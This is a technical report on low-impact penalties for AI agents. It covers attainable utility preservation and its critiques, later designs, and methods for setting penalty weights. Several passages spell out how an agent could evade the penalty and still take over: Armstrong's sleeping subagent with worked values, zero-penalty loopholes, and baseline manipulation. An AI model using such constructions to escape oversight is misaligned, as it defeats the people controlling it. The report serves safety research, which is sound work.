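The lower threshold is an improvement, but only weak evidence that the formula detects a gain in power. At λ = 0.2, the agent leaves the switch alone because the penalty for walking to the goal has become too large, and it would presumably refuse an equally long walk in a level with no off-switch. Turner presented the result as a sanity check and left open whether the formula favours mild plans in richer environments.

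Krakovna thought testing on one gridworld was far too little and outlined a better test. The agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should make the agent choose the first, modest plan at some λ. She expected agent-reward AUP to jump straight from the takeover to doing nothing as λ rose. The wire example suggests that this depends on the environment. The agent makes that jump if the steps of the modest plan also advance the takeover, and otherwise chooses the modest plan at some λ.

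Turner and colleagues ran the other test in SafeLife. At a reviewer's suggestion, they used the main reward as the auxiliary reward and compared the agent with one trained without a penalty by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The two agents earned similar rewards and caused similar side effects. Turner and colleagues explained that changes in the agent's ability to earn its main reward did not correlate with side effects. For example, trampling a green pattern on the way to a red one does not affect how many red ones the agent can clear.

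### Pursuing a goal without becoming abler at it

Turner summarised the idea behind the formulas as optimising an objective without becoming more able to optimise it. Rohin Shah, who had followed the work closely, could not make sense of this. Optimising for something over time means arranging for more of it to happen later, which is hard to distinguish from becoming more able to bring it about. The only exception Shah could see was actions that achieve the objective immediately. His closest interpretation was that the agent should be greedy, which he thought would limit an AI so much that it would be useless.

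Turner answered with the example of a factory manager. The owner asks for a lot of paperclips this month but threatens to fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner then described three plans: make ten paperclips a day, make ten a day while keeping in reserve a planet-wide conglomerate that could make millions, or take over the planet and make millions. The manager earns no more under the second plan than under the first but has far more power, so earnings and power do seem to be separable.

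Shah replied that the instruction is clear only because it names the forbidden acts. He asked whether the manager may repair machines that break, buy another factory, force workers to stay longer, or switch to a steel supplier whose product has fewer defects. He was also unsure what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner agreed that these were good questions but still felt that there was a real concept underneath.

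The formula doesn't treat Shah's cases as an owner would. If a machine breaks and repairing it is the best thing the robot can do, the repair raises the best future value above what waiting would give, and the penalty is the full λ/γ. An upgrade that was the robot's best plan would incur the same penalty. A commenter raised a similar case about AUP in general. If an AI has to invent a better solar cell and starts by reading a materials science textbook, is learning materials science a forbidden gain? Turner answered that it depends on how much power the reading brings compared with other plans. Under formula (5), the penalty depends on whether reading is the best available step towards a solar cell, which it probably is.

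Another reader worried that the agent would never take an action whose reward comes several steps later, such as reaching for wire to make paperclips. Turner pointed out that the agent maximises its total reward over time, so it can accept penalties now for a larger reward later. Designers could also reward the intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping. The reader objected that if people reward each movement they think is useful, the agent may do little more than a person would have thought of, and a system trained to imitate people might work just as well.

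Shah also argued that a perfectly informed agent never gains power in the formal sense. If it knows it can take over the factory, its attainable utility already includes the takeover, and it learns nothing new by carrying out the plan. Its value rises only because the reward gets closer. Turner replied that people judge power by the easy opportunities that someone of roughly human ability could notice and use, so an agent that acquires a fortune has gained power even if it always could have. Shah objected that a definition based on human intuition is like telling an AI to be nice. Turner later agreed that an agent in some sense "always had" the power it gains, extended the argument to worlds with chance events, and became more pessimistic about finding a clean formula.

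Shah suggested that designers who want mild behaviour should use methods that aim at it directly, such as satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough, or quantilisers, which pick at random from some top fraction of plans. He thought agent-reward AUP was similar in spirit to these methods but harder to understand. The ceiling supports this comparison, because the penalty discourages the best action in a state by the same amount however much power the action brings.

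### What the penalty no longer protects

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, pointed out that leaving out the immediate reward is safe only if it is safe for the agent to take whichever action earns the most reward in a single step. The first takeover example shows the danger. The robot earns 1 on the step in which it takes the neighbouring line. Suppose it also earns 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.99, the best future value after the takeover is 100. If the robot waits, it can take the line on the next step, so the best future value is again 100. The difference is zero, so formula (5) gives the takeover no penalty at any λ, and the takeover earns twice as much reward as a widget.

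This example works only if the takeover yields reward within one step, and a real robot would need many steps. But the designers choose how long a step is, and a stronger agent can do more in each one. An agent that plans in day-long steps could do a lot of damage before the comparison begins.

Counting only increases also leaves some damage unpenalised. In the factory state, formula (5) doesn't penalise wearing out the machines, although this makes the robot itself worse off. Damage to things that don't affect the main reward goes unpenalised even if decreases count. Krakovna saw this as a flaw in the whole approach. Random auxiliary rewards can protect a vase, at least if the penalty counts decreases, because some of them will depend on vases, but a penalty on gains in the main reward can't avoid side effects even in principle.

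Turner accepted that agent-reward AUP is "wildly inappropriate" for problems like SafeLife and said that it addresses a different danger. A very capable system would know that breaking vases gets it into trouble, and would not break them while people had power over it. He therefore prioritised stopping it from taking that power. Random auxiliary rewards do not prevent the agent from gaining power when it can hold them constant with a device that controls its observations.

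Krakovna answered with an example of a catastrophe that involves no power grab. An AI in a biology laboratory earns its reward by designing novel viruses, and one escapes by accident and kills most life on Earth. If the pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, agent-reward AUP would penalise it for reading biology textbooks but not for the pandemic. Krakovna noted that other global disasters people worry about, such as accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, can also happen without anyone taking over the world. The 2019 formula might at least register a pandemic through some of its auxiliary goals. Losing that chance seems to be the most serious drawback of the change, since the agent's own reward often doesn't depend on whether people survive.

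Shah asked why limiting the AI's ability to earn its own reward should protect people's ability to get what they want. Shah argued that an event matters to people when it changes that ability, and that the AI's reward differs from what people want, or there would be no need for a penalty. The link could be the AI's power, because an AI with little power leaves everyone else about as able as before. But Shah doubted that the penalty keeps power low unless it is so strong that the agent does nothing. Turner's defence is that an agent takes power for its own purposes, so a power grab has to show up in its ability to earn its own reward. That is reasonable for an agent that has yet to gain any power, but it fails for one whose best plan already includes the takeover, because V_R then does not need to rise.

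### Choosing the no-op

Formula (5) leaves one arbitrary choice, the no-op itself. In 2020 Turner thought designers would not have to choose it carefully and that even a randomly selected action would work. He expected problems only if the chosen action systematically helped the agent get better at its main goal.

The formula also fails when the baseline is harmful. Suppose that in the factory state, the no-op is replaced with a random action that drops a tool into the machinery and cuts the best future value to 500. Completing the takeover still leads to 1,000, and its penalty is still 1.01λ. Making a widget still leads to 990, but this now counts as a gain of 490. The denominator is 990 − 495 = 495, so the widget's penalty rises from zero to 0.99λ. Useful work and a takeover now have nearly the same penalty, because almost anything is a gain compared with dropping the tool.

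By the time of the 2021 AXRP interview, Turner considered the no-op an unsolved problem. Some environments don't have one. If the world branches like a tree and the agent must move down a branch at every step, every action closes off some options. Turner suggested that a good no-op is one after which the agent can still do the right thing once people tell it what that is, or has lost that ability through no fault of its own. This suits a robot that can sit still and wait for correction, but not one that must make irreversible choices quickly. Turner remembered concluding that the idea was incomplete.

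Turner suggested one possible way to generate a default where designers have none. In a simple environment, the default could be whatever best preserves or increases the agent's ability to achieve many random goals. An agent that compares itself with this default would walk around a box rather than push it into a corner, which can't be undone. Turner would not use this default in the real world, where it would mean accumulating resources. Daniel Filan, the host, proposed a default that only maintains the agent's present power. Turner found that plausible but thought both defaults would lead the agent to interfere in the gridworld where sushi moves along a belt, because letting the sushi fall off the end closes an option.

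Another idea, from the summer of 2018, was that a very capable agent's default could be to press a button asking its engineers to inspect its plan, and then do nothing for a month or two. If the engineers disliked the plan, they would shut the agent down, leaving its ability close to zero. Carrying on with a plan they would reject would then look like an enormous gain in ability compared with the default. The penalty would reflect human judgement without anyone writing down human values. But the scheme depends on the engineers understanding the plan, which a very capable agent could prevent. Turner told AXRP that he had not thought about these schemes for a while.

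### The subagent that takes N or N+1 turns

The construction in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* lets a subagent hide gains in side goals. Turner expected formula (2) and its successors to rule this out. He asked why an agent would build a subagent that keeps the agent's ability to earn the main reward at its old level, since that seems to defeat the purpose of having one.

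Armstrong sent him an answer, based on a problem that a forum user called Ofer had pointed out. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build a subagent and this is close to the best plan for the main reward. The agent programs the subagent as follows:

- If construction takes exactly N turns, the subagent restrains its maker for one turn and then maximises the main reward.
- If construction takes N+1 turns, the subagent maximises the main reward at once.

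At any turn during construction, the agent can keep building, finish on time and then lose a turn, or it can pause and finish a turn late. The subagent starts work at the same time either way, so F(a) equals F(∅) and the penalty is zero. With γ = 0.99, the lost turn lowers the value of the plan by 1%. Once the subagent is running, the agent can idle without penalty.

Turner's rule for a zero denominator complicates this exact version. If building the subagent is the best plan, then pausing is equally good, so V(s) equals Q_R(s, ∅) and the rule tells the agent to do nothing. The pause uses up the spare turn, so every remaining turn of construction gets the full penalty.

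But Armstrong assumed only that the subagent is close to the best plan. If a better plan is available, a longer delay avoids the difficulty. In the earlier example, the takeover needs five steps and is worth 1,000 once complete. Now the robot spends ten turns building a subagent that sleeps for five turns before carrying out the same takeover. Throughout construction, the robot could still drop the project and take over directly, which is worth 951. The best future value is therefore 951 whether the robot builds or waits, and it remains 951 once the subagent is finished and asleep, so the penalty is zero at every step. The denominator stays positive because starting the direct takeover would beat waiting.

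| Plan | Value at λ = 10 | Value at λ = 100 | Value at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make widgets forever | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Take over directly | 901 | 456 | −3,999 |
| Build the sleeping subagent | 818 | 818 | 818 |

The robot takes over directly at λ = 10 and sends the subagent at λ = 100 or 1,000. No value of λ makes it produce widgets instead. This happens because V_R can be higher than V_AUP. V_R includes the value of the takeover from the start, so it never rises. The subagent lets the robot collect that value without the penalties that kept V_AUP low.

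Turner had foreseen a related device that would check whether the agent was running its no-op. He compared the situation to wireheading, where the solution is to find the bad design choice instead of patching each trick. He acknowledged that the subagent problem had survived all his repairs, and took this as some evidence, though not strong, that it was harder than the others. People had often declared that some flaw doomed AUP, and a change of design had then fixed it. Citing Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success from past ones, he said he would be surprised if this flaw could not be fixed.

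That record seems a poor guide here. A handful of researchers noticed and repaired the earlier flaws, and the repaired designs never faced an optimiser looking for the next one. The same subagent also exposes a more basic problem than a faulty choice of no-op. Even a longer or cleverer default must leave the agent with a lower best future value than acting does, and it may not do so if the agent could take over at any time.

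Turner also noted that the formula penalises small rises in the agent's ability even when its plan gains no power overall. This gives the agent an incentive to smooth out these fluctuations and to commit itself to permanent inaction as early as it can. Building a subagent is one way to do this, though probably not the easiest. At the end of his series of posts, Turner gave a 65% chance that, for superhuman agents, penalising gains in the agent's own attainable utility works better than penalising other gains, and a 25% chance that a simple closed-form solution to catastrophe avoidance exists. In 2021 he told AXRP that he leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to remove the motive for taking power within the framework of utility maximisation. He still saw a chance for some measure that penalises an agent for becoming vastly better at its main goal but not for making widgets.

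### Separate safeguards and people's own power

Later designs rely less on the penalty or measure something else. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* keeps an AUP-style low-impact term as one of five separate objectives. The others are deference to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, truthfulness and a limited reward for the task. The weights are so far apart that the agent never trades a higher-ranked objective for a lower one. A separate objective therefore protects the off-switch, whereas in Correction its protection depended entirely on whether the penalty for walking to the goal was too high.

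This division of labour fits Turner's view of how far AUP makes an AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. He said on the AXRP podcast that some variants help with the off-switch, but that AUP does little against manipulation unless the agent is manipulating people to gain power. He would not call a capable AUP agent corrigible.

The more radical change is to measure people's ability and leave out the agent's. Turner had told AXRP that people's possible actions are very hard to write down. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham tackle this problem in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their robot has no reward for any task. It uses a model of the world to estimate the probability that each person would reach each goal they might have. It never tries to find out which goals people really have.

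A goal in this scheme is an event, such as ending the year with a painted car. If V is the probability of reaching a goal, a person's power is

W = log₂ (sum of V^ζ over all the person's possible goals)

where ζ is a number above 1, for example 2. If the factory's manager can make sure of widgets, painted cars or sorted parcels, whichever she prefers, the sum is 3 and her power is 1.58 bits. If the robot takes over and only widgets are possible, the sum is 1 and her power is zero. The exponent lowers the value of unreliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at probability one half each, has none when ζ is 2.

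The robot's objective combines everyone's power in a way that favours equality. In one setting, the robot tries to minimise the sum of 1 ÷ 2^W across people, where W is a person's power in bits. Two people with 1 bit each have a sum of 1. If one has 2 bits and the other none, the sum is 1.25, so the robot prefers the equal split even though the total number of bits is the same. The robot also maximises only softly, picking better actions more often but not always the best one. Heitzig and Potham intend this as a guard against over-optimising a flawed measure.

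In their model, people act partly from habit, make mistakes, and plan as if the robot will do the worst thing it has not ruled out. The last assumption is meant to give the robot a reason to make promises and label its own buttons properly. If the robot promises to respond to a command in a certain way, people can count on it, and their estimated power rises.

Several of the loopholes don't work against this objective. It doesn't compare acting with a no-op, so the subagent can't exploit that comparison. A pandemic would count heavily because the people it killed could no longer reach their goals. The escape of Krakovna's virus would be one of the worst things the robot could allow, whether or not the robot gained anything by it.

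However, nothing in the objective limits the robot's own power. A robot that ran every factory and reliably did what anyone asked would score very well, and the designers would have to trust it to keep doing so. Somebody also has to supply the set of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham use simple events as the goals, partly so that a robot could derive them from its general model of the world without data on individuals. But the measure still depends on the robot's model of how each person thinks and behaves, and a robot capable enough to worry about will know far more about that model's mistakes than its designers do.

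## How large the penalty must be

No penalty weight stops the sleeping subagent, because its measured penalty is zero. For plans that the formula does penalise, designers still have to choose the weight λ, usually without knowing in advance what an agent could gain from a takeover. Turner proposed starting with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing, then gradually relaxing it until the agent does something useful.

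### Relaxing the penalty step by step

Writing under his forum name, TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, worked out when this procedure is safe. Each plan has a utility, which is its total discounted main reward, and an impact, which is its total discounted penalty before λ comes in. The agent picks the plan with the highest value of

utility − impact ÷ allowance

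The allowance, called R in the post, is 1/λ. This report uses R for the main reward. The agent does nothing if the allowance is close to zero, and behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser if it is very large.

Suppose doing nothing has a utility and impact of 0, a reasonable plan has utility 0.5 and impact 1, and a catastrophe has utility 1 and impact 10. The reasonable plan beats doing nothing when 0.5 − 1 ÷ allowance is positive, that is, when the allowance is above 2. The catastrophe beats the reasonable plan when its extra 0.5 of utility outweighs its extra 9 of impact, that is, when the allowance is above 18. The agent carries out the reasonable plan when the allowance is between 2 and 18 (λ between 0.5 and about 0.056).

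At an allowance of 10, the catastrophe is as good for the agent as doing nothing, but the agent has a better option. If designers start at 0.6 and double the allowance after each trial, the agent does nothing at 0.6 and 1.2 and starts work at 2.4. Any multiplier below 9 is small enough, because it can't take the allowance from below 2 to above 18.

Turner calls a set of plans α-buffered if no catastrophe can become the best plan until the allowance is at least 1 + α times the value at which a reasonable plan does. The example is 8-buffered. To guarantee a buffer, designers don't have to list every plan. With utilities between 0 and 1, they need the smallest impact of any catastrophe, the largest impact of any reasonable plan, and the highest and lowest utility that they would count as reasonable. This condition is enough:

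(smallest catastrophic impact ÷ largest reasonable impact) × (highest − lowest reasonable utility) ≥ 1 + α

If every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of the most impactful reasonable plan, and reasonable utilities span 0.3, the left side is 10 × 0.3 = 3 and the plans are 2-buffered. A sharper version of the condition also uses the lowest reasonable utility. If that utility is 0.4, the ratio rises to (10 − 1) × 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 4.5. The post calls this 4.5-buffering, although by its own definition α is 3.5.

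The buffer is only a ratio, so the designers can't use it to choose a starting allowance. Even an allowance of 1 might be far too large. Turner suggests starting from the impact of making one paperclip, as in the 2018 version.

### What the condition can promise

In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. No sensible allowance would stop it, so Hobson preferred a hard limit on impact. Turner replied that utilities lie between 0 and 1. That rules out the example as stated, but scaling utilities to fit this range gives ordinary work a tiny utility compared with a takeover.

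Suppose a takeover is worth 100,000 and steady widget-making is worth 50. After rescaling, the takeover has utility 1 and the widgets 0.0005. If their impacts are 10 and 1, the takeover beats doing nothing once the allowance exceeds 10, while the widgets need an allowance above 2,000. As the allowance rises, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to the takeover, even though the takeover has ten times the impact. The condition fails here because 10 × 0.0005 is far below 1. A factor of ten is enough only when reasonable plans earn more than a tenth of what a catastrophe would earn. In general, the impact ratio has to exceed the utility ratio, which is 2,000 here.

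A hard limit handles this case better, because with any limit from 1 up to just below 10, the agent makes widgets however much the takeover is worth. Turner answered that there are good theoretical as well as computational reasons to avoid constraints, and the post prefers subtraction because subtraction tends to make catastrophes optimal later. For an agent that could gain enormously from a takeover, Hobson's objection seems stronger.

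Both methods fail if the impact measurement is wrong. In the next table, the reasonable plan still has utility 0.5 and impact 1, and only the catastrophe's measured impact changes.

| Measured impact of the catastrophe | Allowances at which the agent carries out the reasonable plan | Allowances at which it carries out the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 18 | above 18 |
| 5 | 2 to 8 | above 8 |
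| 3 | 2 to 4 | above 4 |
| 2 | none | above 2 |
| 0.5 | none | above 0.5 |
| 0 | none | all |

A loophole that cuts the catastrophe's measured impact from 10 to 2 is enough to remove the safe range of penalty sizes. If the loophole cuts it to zero, the catastrophe scores 1 and the reasonable plan scores at most 0.5, so the agent causes the catastrophe even at the strictest setting the designers try. Starting with a strict penalty therefore gives them no warning. A hard limit on measured impact doesn't help either, because a plan with no measured impact is within every limit.

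The theorem therefore implies that designers can find a useful setting without passing through a dangerous one if the measure scores every catastrophe far enough above the useful plans. It doesn't establish whether the measure does so. Turner acknowledged that reasoning about the ratio would stay informal, but considered it progress that the reasoning would at least be "about the right thing". For a strong optimiser, the ratio depends on the lowest-scoring catastrophe among all the plans the agent can find, including those nobody has imagined. The devices, subagents and locks described earlier are all ways of lowering that minimum.

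Some bad outcomes may not have an unusually large impact. Turner collected objections to the whole approach in a LessWrong question, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, and quoted one from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expected people to lose control gradually as they rely on AI to cope with a world that changes ever faster. An AI built to help with that is supposed to have large effects, so he asked in what sense the terrible situations have more impact than the intended ones. If they don't, there is no buffer between the two.

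The same list includes two practical problems. Starting with a strict penalty and relaxing it slowly adds training time, and competition pushes developers to skip such steps. And if several developers have powerful agents that they can't align, the first to relax the penalty too far, or to drop it, "ends the game" for everyone.

### Shah's three-way conflict

In 2018, Rohin Shah argued that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), prevent every catastrophic plan, and still let the AI do useful things. Meeting two of these goals is easy. For example, a penalty of 1.01 for every action except the no-op doesn't depend on human values and prevents every catastrophe, but the agent never does anything. Shah pointed out that this penalty met all of Turner's proposed criteria for a good impact measure except the one requiring the measure to be a natural concept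 rather than an arbitrary one.

Shah used designing a robot to care for elderly people as an example of a useful task. Shah tentatively claimed that AUP would either rule this out or, for some main goal and plan, permit a catastrophe. One reason was that people might learn from the design how to build a dangerous AI, in which case measured impact would not distinguish the useful plan from the disastrous one.

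Turner first replied that AUP reflects some human values without anyone writing them down, because the agent avoids behaviour that would make people switch it off. Shah thought this captured part of what is needed but depended heavily on the environment, and would not lead the agent to stop an asteroid, for example. Shah added that if the effect were strong, AUP would amount to a way of learning human values, which Turner had wanted to avoid depending on. Turner answered that the method needs no value-learning input.

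Turner also questioned how much anyone could conclude so early. He had worked on the method for two months, had probably spent no more than five minutes thinking about how to loosen it, and warned that it is hard to distinguish proving something impossible from failing to see how to do it. Shah agreed that the argument was not a proof and restated it as a test that asks any proposal to explain why the argument does not apply to it, which seems the right way to use it. Turner later abandoned his own longer list of criteria and wrote that Shah's three were "about right".

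Victoria Krakovna shares Shah's doubt but didn't think it mattered much. On AXRP she used Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People don't mind if the water is ordinary but may if it is special, so the measure needs some information about what people want. She suggested that designers could put preferences into the description of the world that the measure uses, or into the weights on different options. Designers would then have to learn preferences anyway, but she thought, without much certainty, that a separate low-impact term makes the agent's reward easier to interpret.

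*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises part of this argument mathematically for agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes. Its benchmark is the best result designers could expect from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of the designers' preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, achieving nothing and harming nobody. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set no higher than this benchmark.

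Their first theorem gives the minimum information about the designers' preferences that the score must contain for a highly capable agent to avoid catastrophe. This minimum grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable. For a coding agent, they estimate it at millions or billions of terabytes.

The theorem treats outcomes, or in an extended version clusters of similar outcomes, as unrelated, so learning that people dislike one reveals nothing about the others. Human preferences are surely more structured than that. The theorem also assumes that the designers fix the score without knowing the agent's environment. AUP computes its penalty from Q-values, which depend on the environment, so the theorem doesn't rule out AUP.

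A later theorem in the paper is more encouraging for the plan to start strict. However little information the score contains, some score and some degree of restraint let the agent beat the benchmark, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The restraint is a penalty for straying from those default policies, so it applies to a takeover regardless of how the takeover affects Q-values. But Marklund and colleagues prove only that a good setting exists, and only for the average result. Designers would still have to find that setting, and a good average does not rule out the occasional catastrophe that Shah wanted a measure to exclude.

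### Ranking the penalty above the task

Designers could also give limiting impact strict priority over the task. In Nayebi's ranking of five objectives, the AUP-type term comes after three other safeguards and just ahead of the task. The agent still maximises a weighted sum, so the ranking holds strictly only if the weights are far enough apart. If the task reward lies between −B and B, changing plans can gain at most 2B. For even the smallest nonzero penalty, c, to outweigh that gain, the weight on impact must exceed 2B ÷ c times the weight on the task. With B = 1 and c = 0.01, it must be more than 200 times as large.

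This amounts to keeping the relaxation plan permanently at its strictest setting. Under Turner's formula with this weight, an agent would never make the widget, which has a penalty of 0.05. Nayebi's term, however, compares features of the present state before and after the action, such as whether the off-switch works, instead of comparing Q-values. If ordinary work leaves these features alone, the robot can work. A takeover that leaves them alone would also be unpenalized by this term, and only the higher-ranked terms would count against it.

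Those terms provide some protection. In the one-round version, the agent can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person's answer. Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty, and only then pursues the task. A loophole plan would therefore need a person's approval, which helps as long as the person can judge the plan. Nayebi also proves that people benefit on balance, but assumes an overseer who refuses whenever the expected result, given what they know, is worse than shutdown.

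The proof also assumes that the agent can always send a truthful message that leads to no penalty. If approved work would change one of the measured features, the agent seems to have a reason to choose truthful messages that make the person refuse.

Errors in the learned terms quickly weaken the guarantee. Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure by a multiple of the error in the whole weighted sum, and the large weight on impact magnifies any error in the impact term. The bound is below 100% only if the error in the impact term is smaller than a quarter of c. With c = 0.01, the estimate of impact would have to be accurate to within 0.0025. Raising the weight doesn't help, because the weighted error grows with it.

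Over many rounds the conditions become very hard to meet, because the benefit of behaving well now has to outweigh everything that could change later. This works only if the agent heavily discounts the future. Nayebi puts the upper limit on the discount factor γ at one third in the most favourable case. The true limit is lower, because the three higher weights must all stay above the weight on impact, and they increase what is at stake later. Including them lowers the limit to one ninth, at which a reward two steps away counts for about 1% as much as an immediate one. Turner's gridworlds used a γ of 0.996. For larger values of γ, Nayebi relies on clipping rewards, which caps how much later steps can count, but clipping that also shrank the impact term would shrink the safety margin too.

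Even below the limit, the bound on failures grows by a factor of 1/γ per round. With γ = 0.1, it is about a billion times larger after ten rounds than after one. The multi-round guarantee is therefore weak unless the learned terms are almost perfect. It also assumes that every subagent the agent launches inherits all five terms, but Armstrong's maker avoids passing them on.

### Adjusting λ after each loss

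Overman and Bayati let experience set λ. In their version, where weaker overseers' scores replace the Q-values, the program observes after each decision how bad the result was, as a loss between 0 and 1. It then updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

The target is the average loss that the designers accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 5% and η = 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a decision without loss lowers it by 0.005. One full loss offsets nineteen decisions without loss, so λ settles where about one decision in twenty causes a full loss. The rule automates Turner's relaxation, except that it keeps lowering λ until a loss occurs. Unless the designers add a floor at zero, a long run without losses can push λ below zero, where the agent earns a bonus for departing from the cautious default.

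Overman and Bayati prove that after n decisions the average loss is at most

target + ((λ_safe − λ_start) ÷ η + 1) ÷ n

where λ_safe is a weight at which the agent always takes the default action, which they assume to be harmless. No assumption about the situations the agent meets is necessary, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks them.

They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled the unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the available action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 detected the violations, so the feedback came from the same model as the choices. These are the averages for ten runs of 100 steps in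 one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*:

| Setting | Violations | Highest λ reached | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

The method kept violations close to the targets, and at the 15% target it matched the unrestrained agent's reward with far fewer violations. For small, frequent, visible violations, this is a better way to set λ than guessing. But each run began at λ = 0, so the method set λ based on violations that had already happened.

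The proof assumes that every action other than the default has a penalty above zero, because otherwise no λ is safe. A loophole breaks this assumption. If a harmful action has no penalty and beats the alternatives, each loss raises λ, which rules out more of the useful actions, but the agent keeps taking the harmful one. A tiny penalty is almost as bad. If the harmful action is worth 1 more than the default and its penalty is 0.001, λ has to reach 1,000, which takes more than 10,000 losses if each one raises λ by 0.095.

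Even when the proof holds, it bounds only the average loss. Over 1,000 decisions, a 5% target allows 50 full losses. If λ_safe is 1 and λ starts at 0, the bound allows another 11 while λ adjusts. Each loss is capped at 1, so the bound does not limit how serious any one of them is. If the only loss in 1,000 decisions were an irreversible takeover, the average would be 0.1%, far below the target. The update would then raise λ by 0.095, but people might no longer be able to restrain the agent. Overman and Bayati say that the method does not suit extremely rare catastrophes and should work alongside monitoring of individual actions.

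Starting with a large penalty weight λ only postpones the problem. If λ starts at 2 and harmful actions become attractive below 1, λ falls to 1 after 200 safe decisions. A target of zero stops the decline, but then the agent never becomes more useful than it was at the start. To prevent the first loss, designers would have to start at a weight that is already safe, but the purpose of the adjustment was to find that weight.
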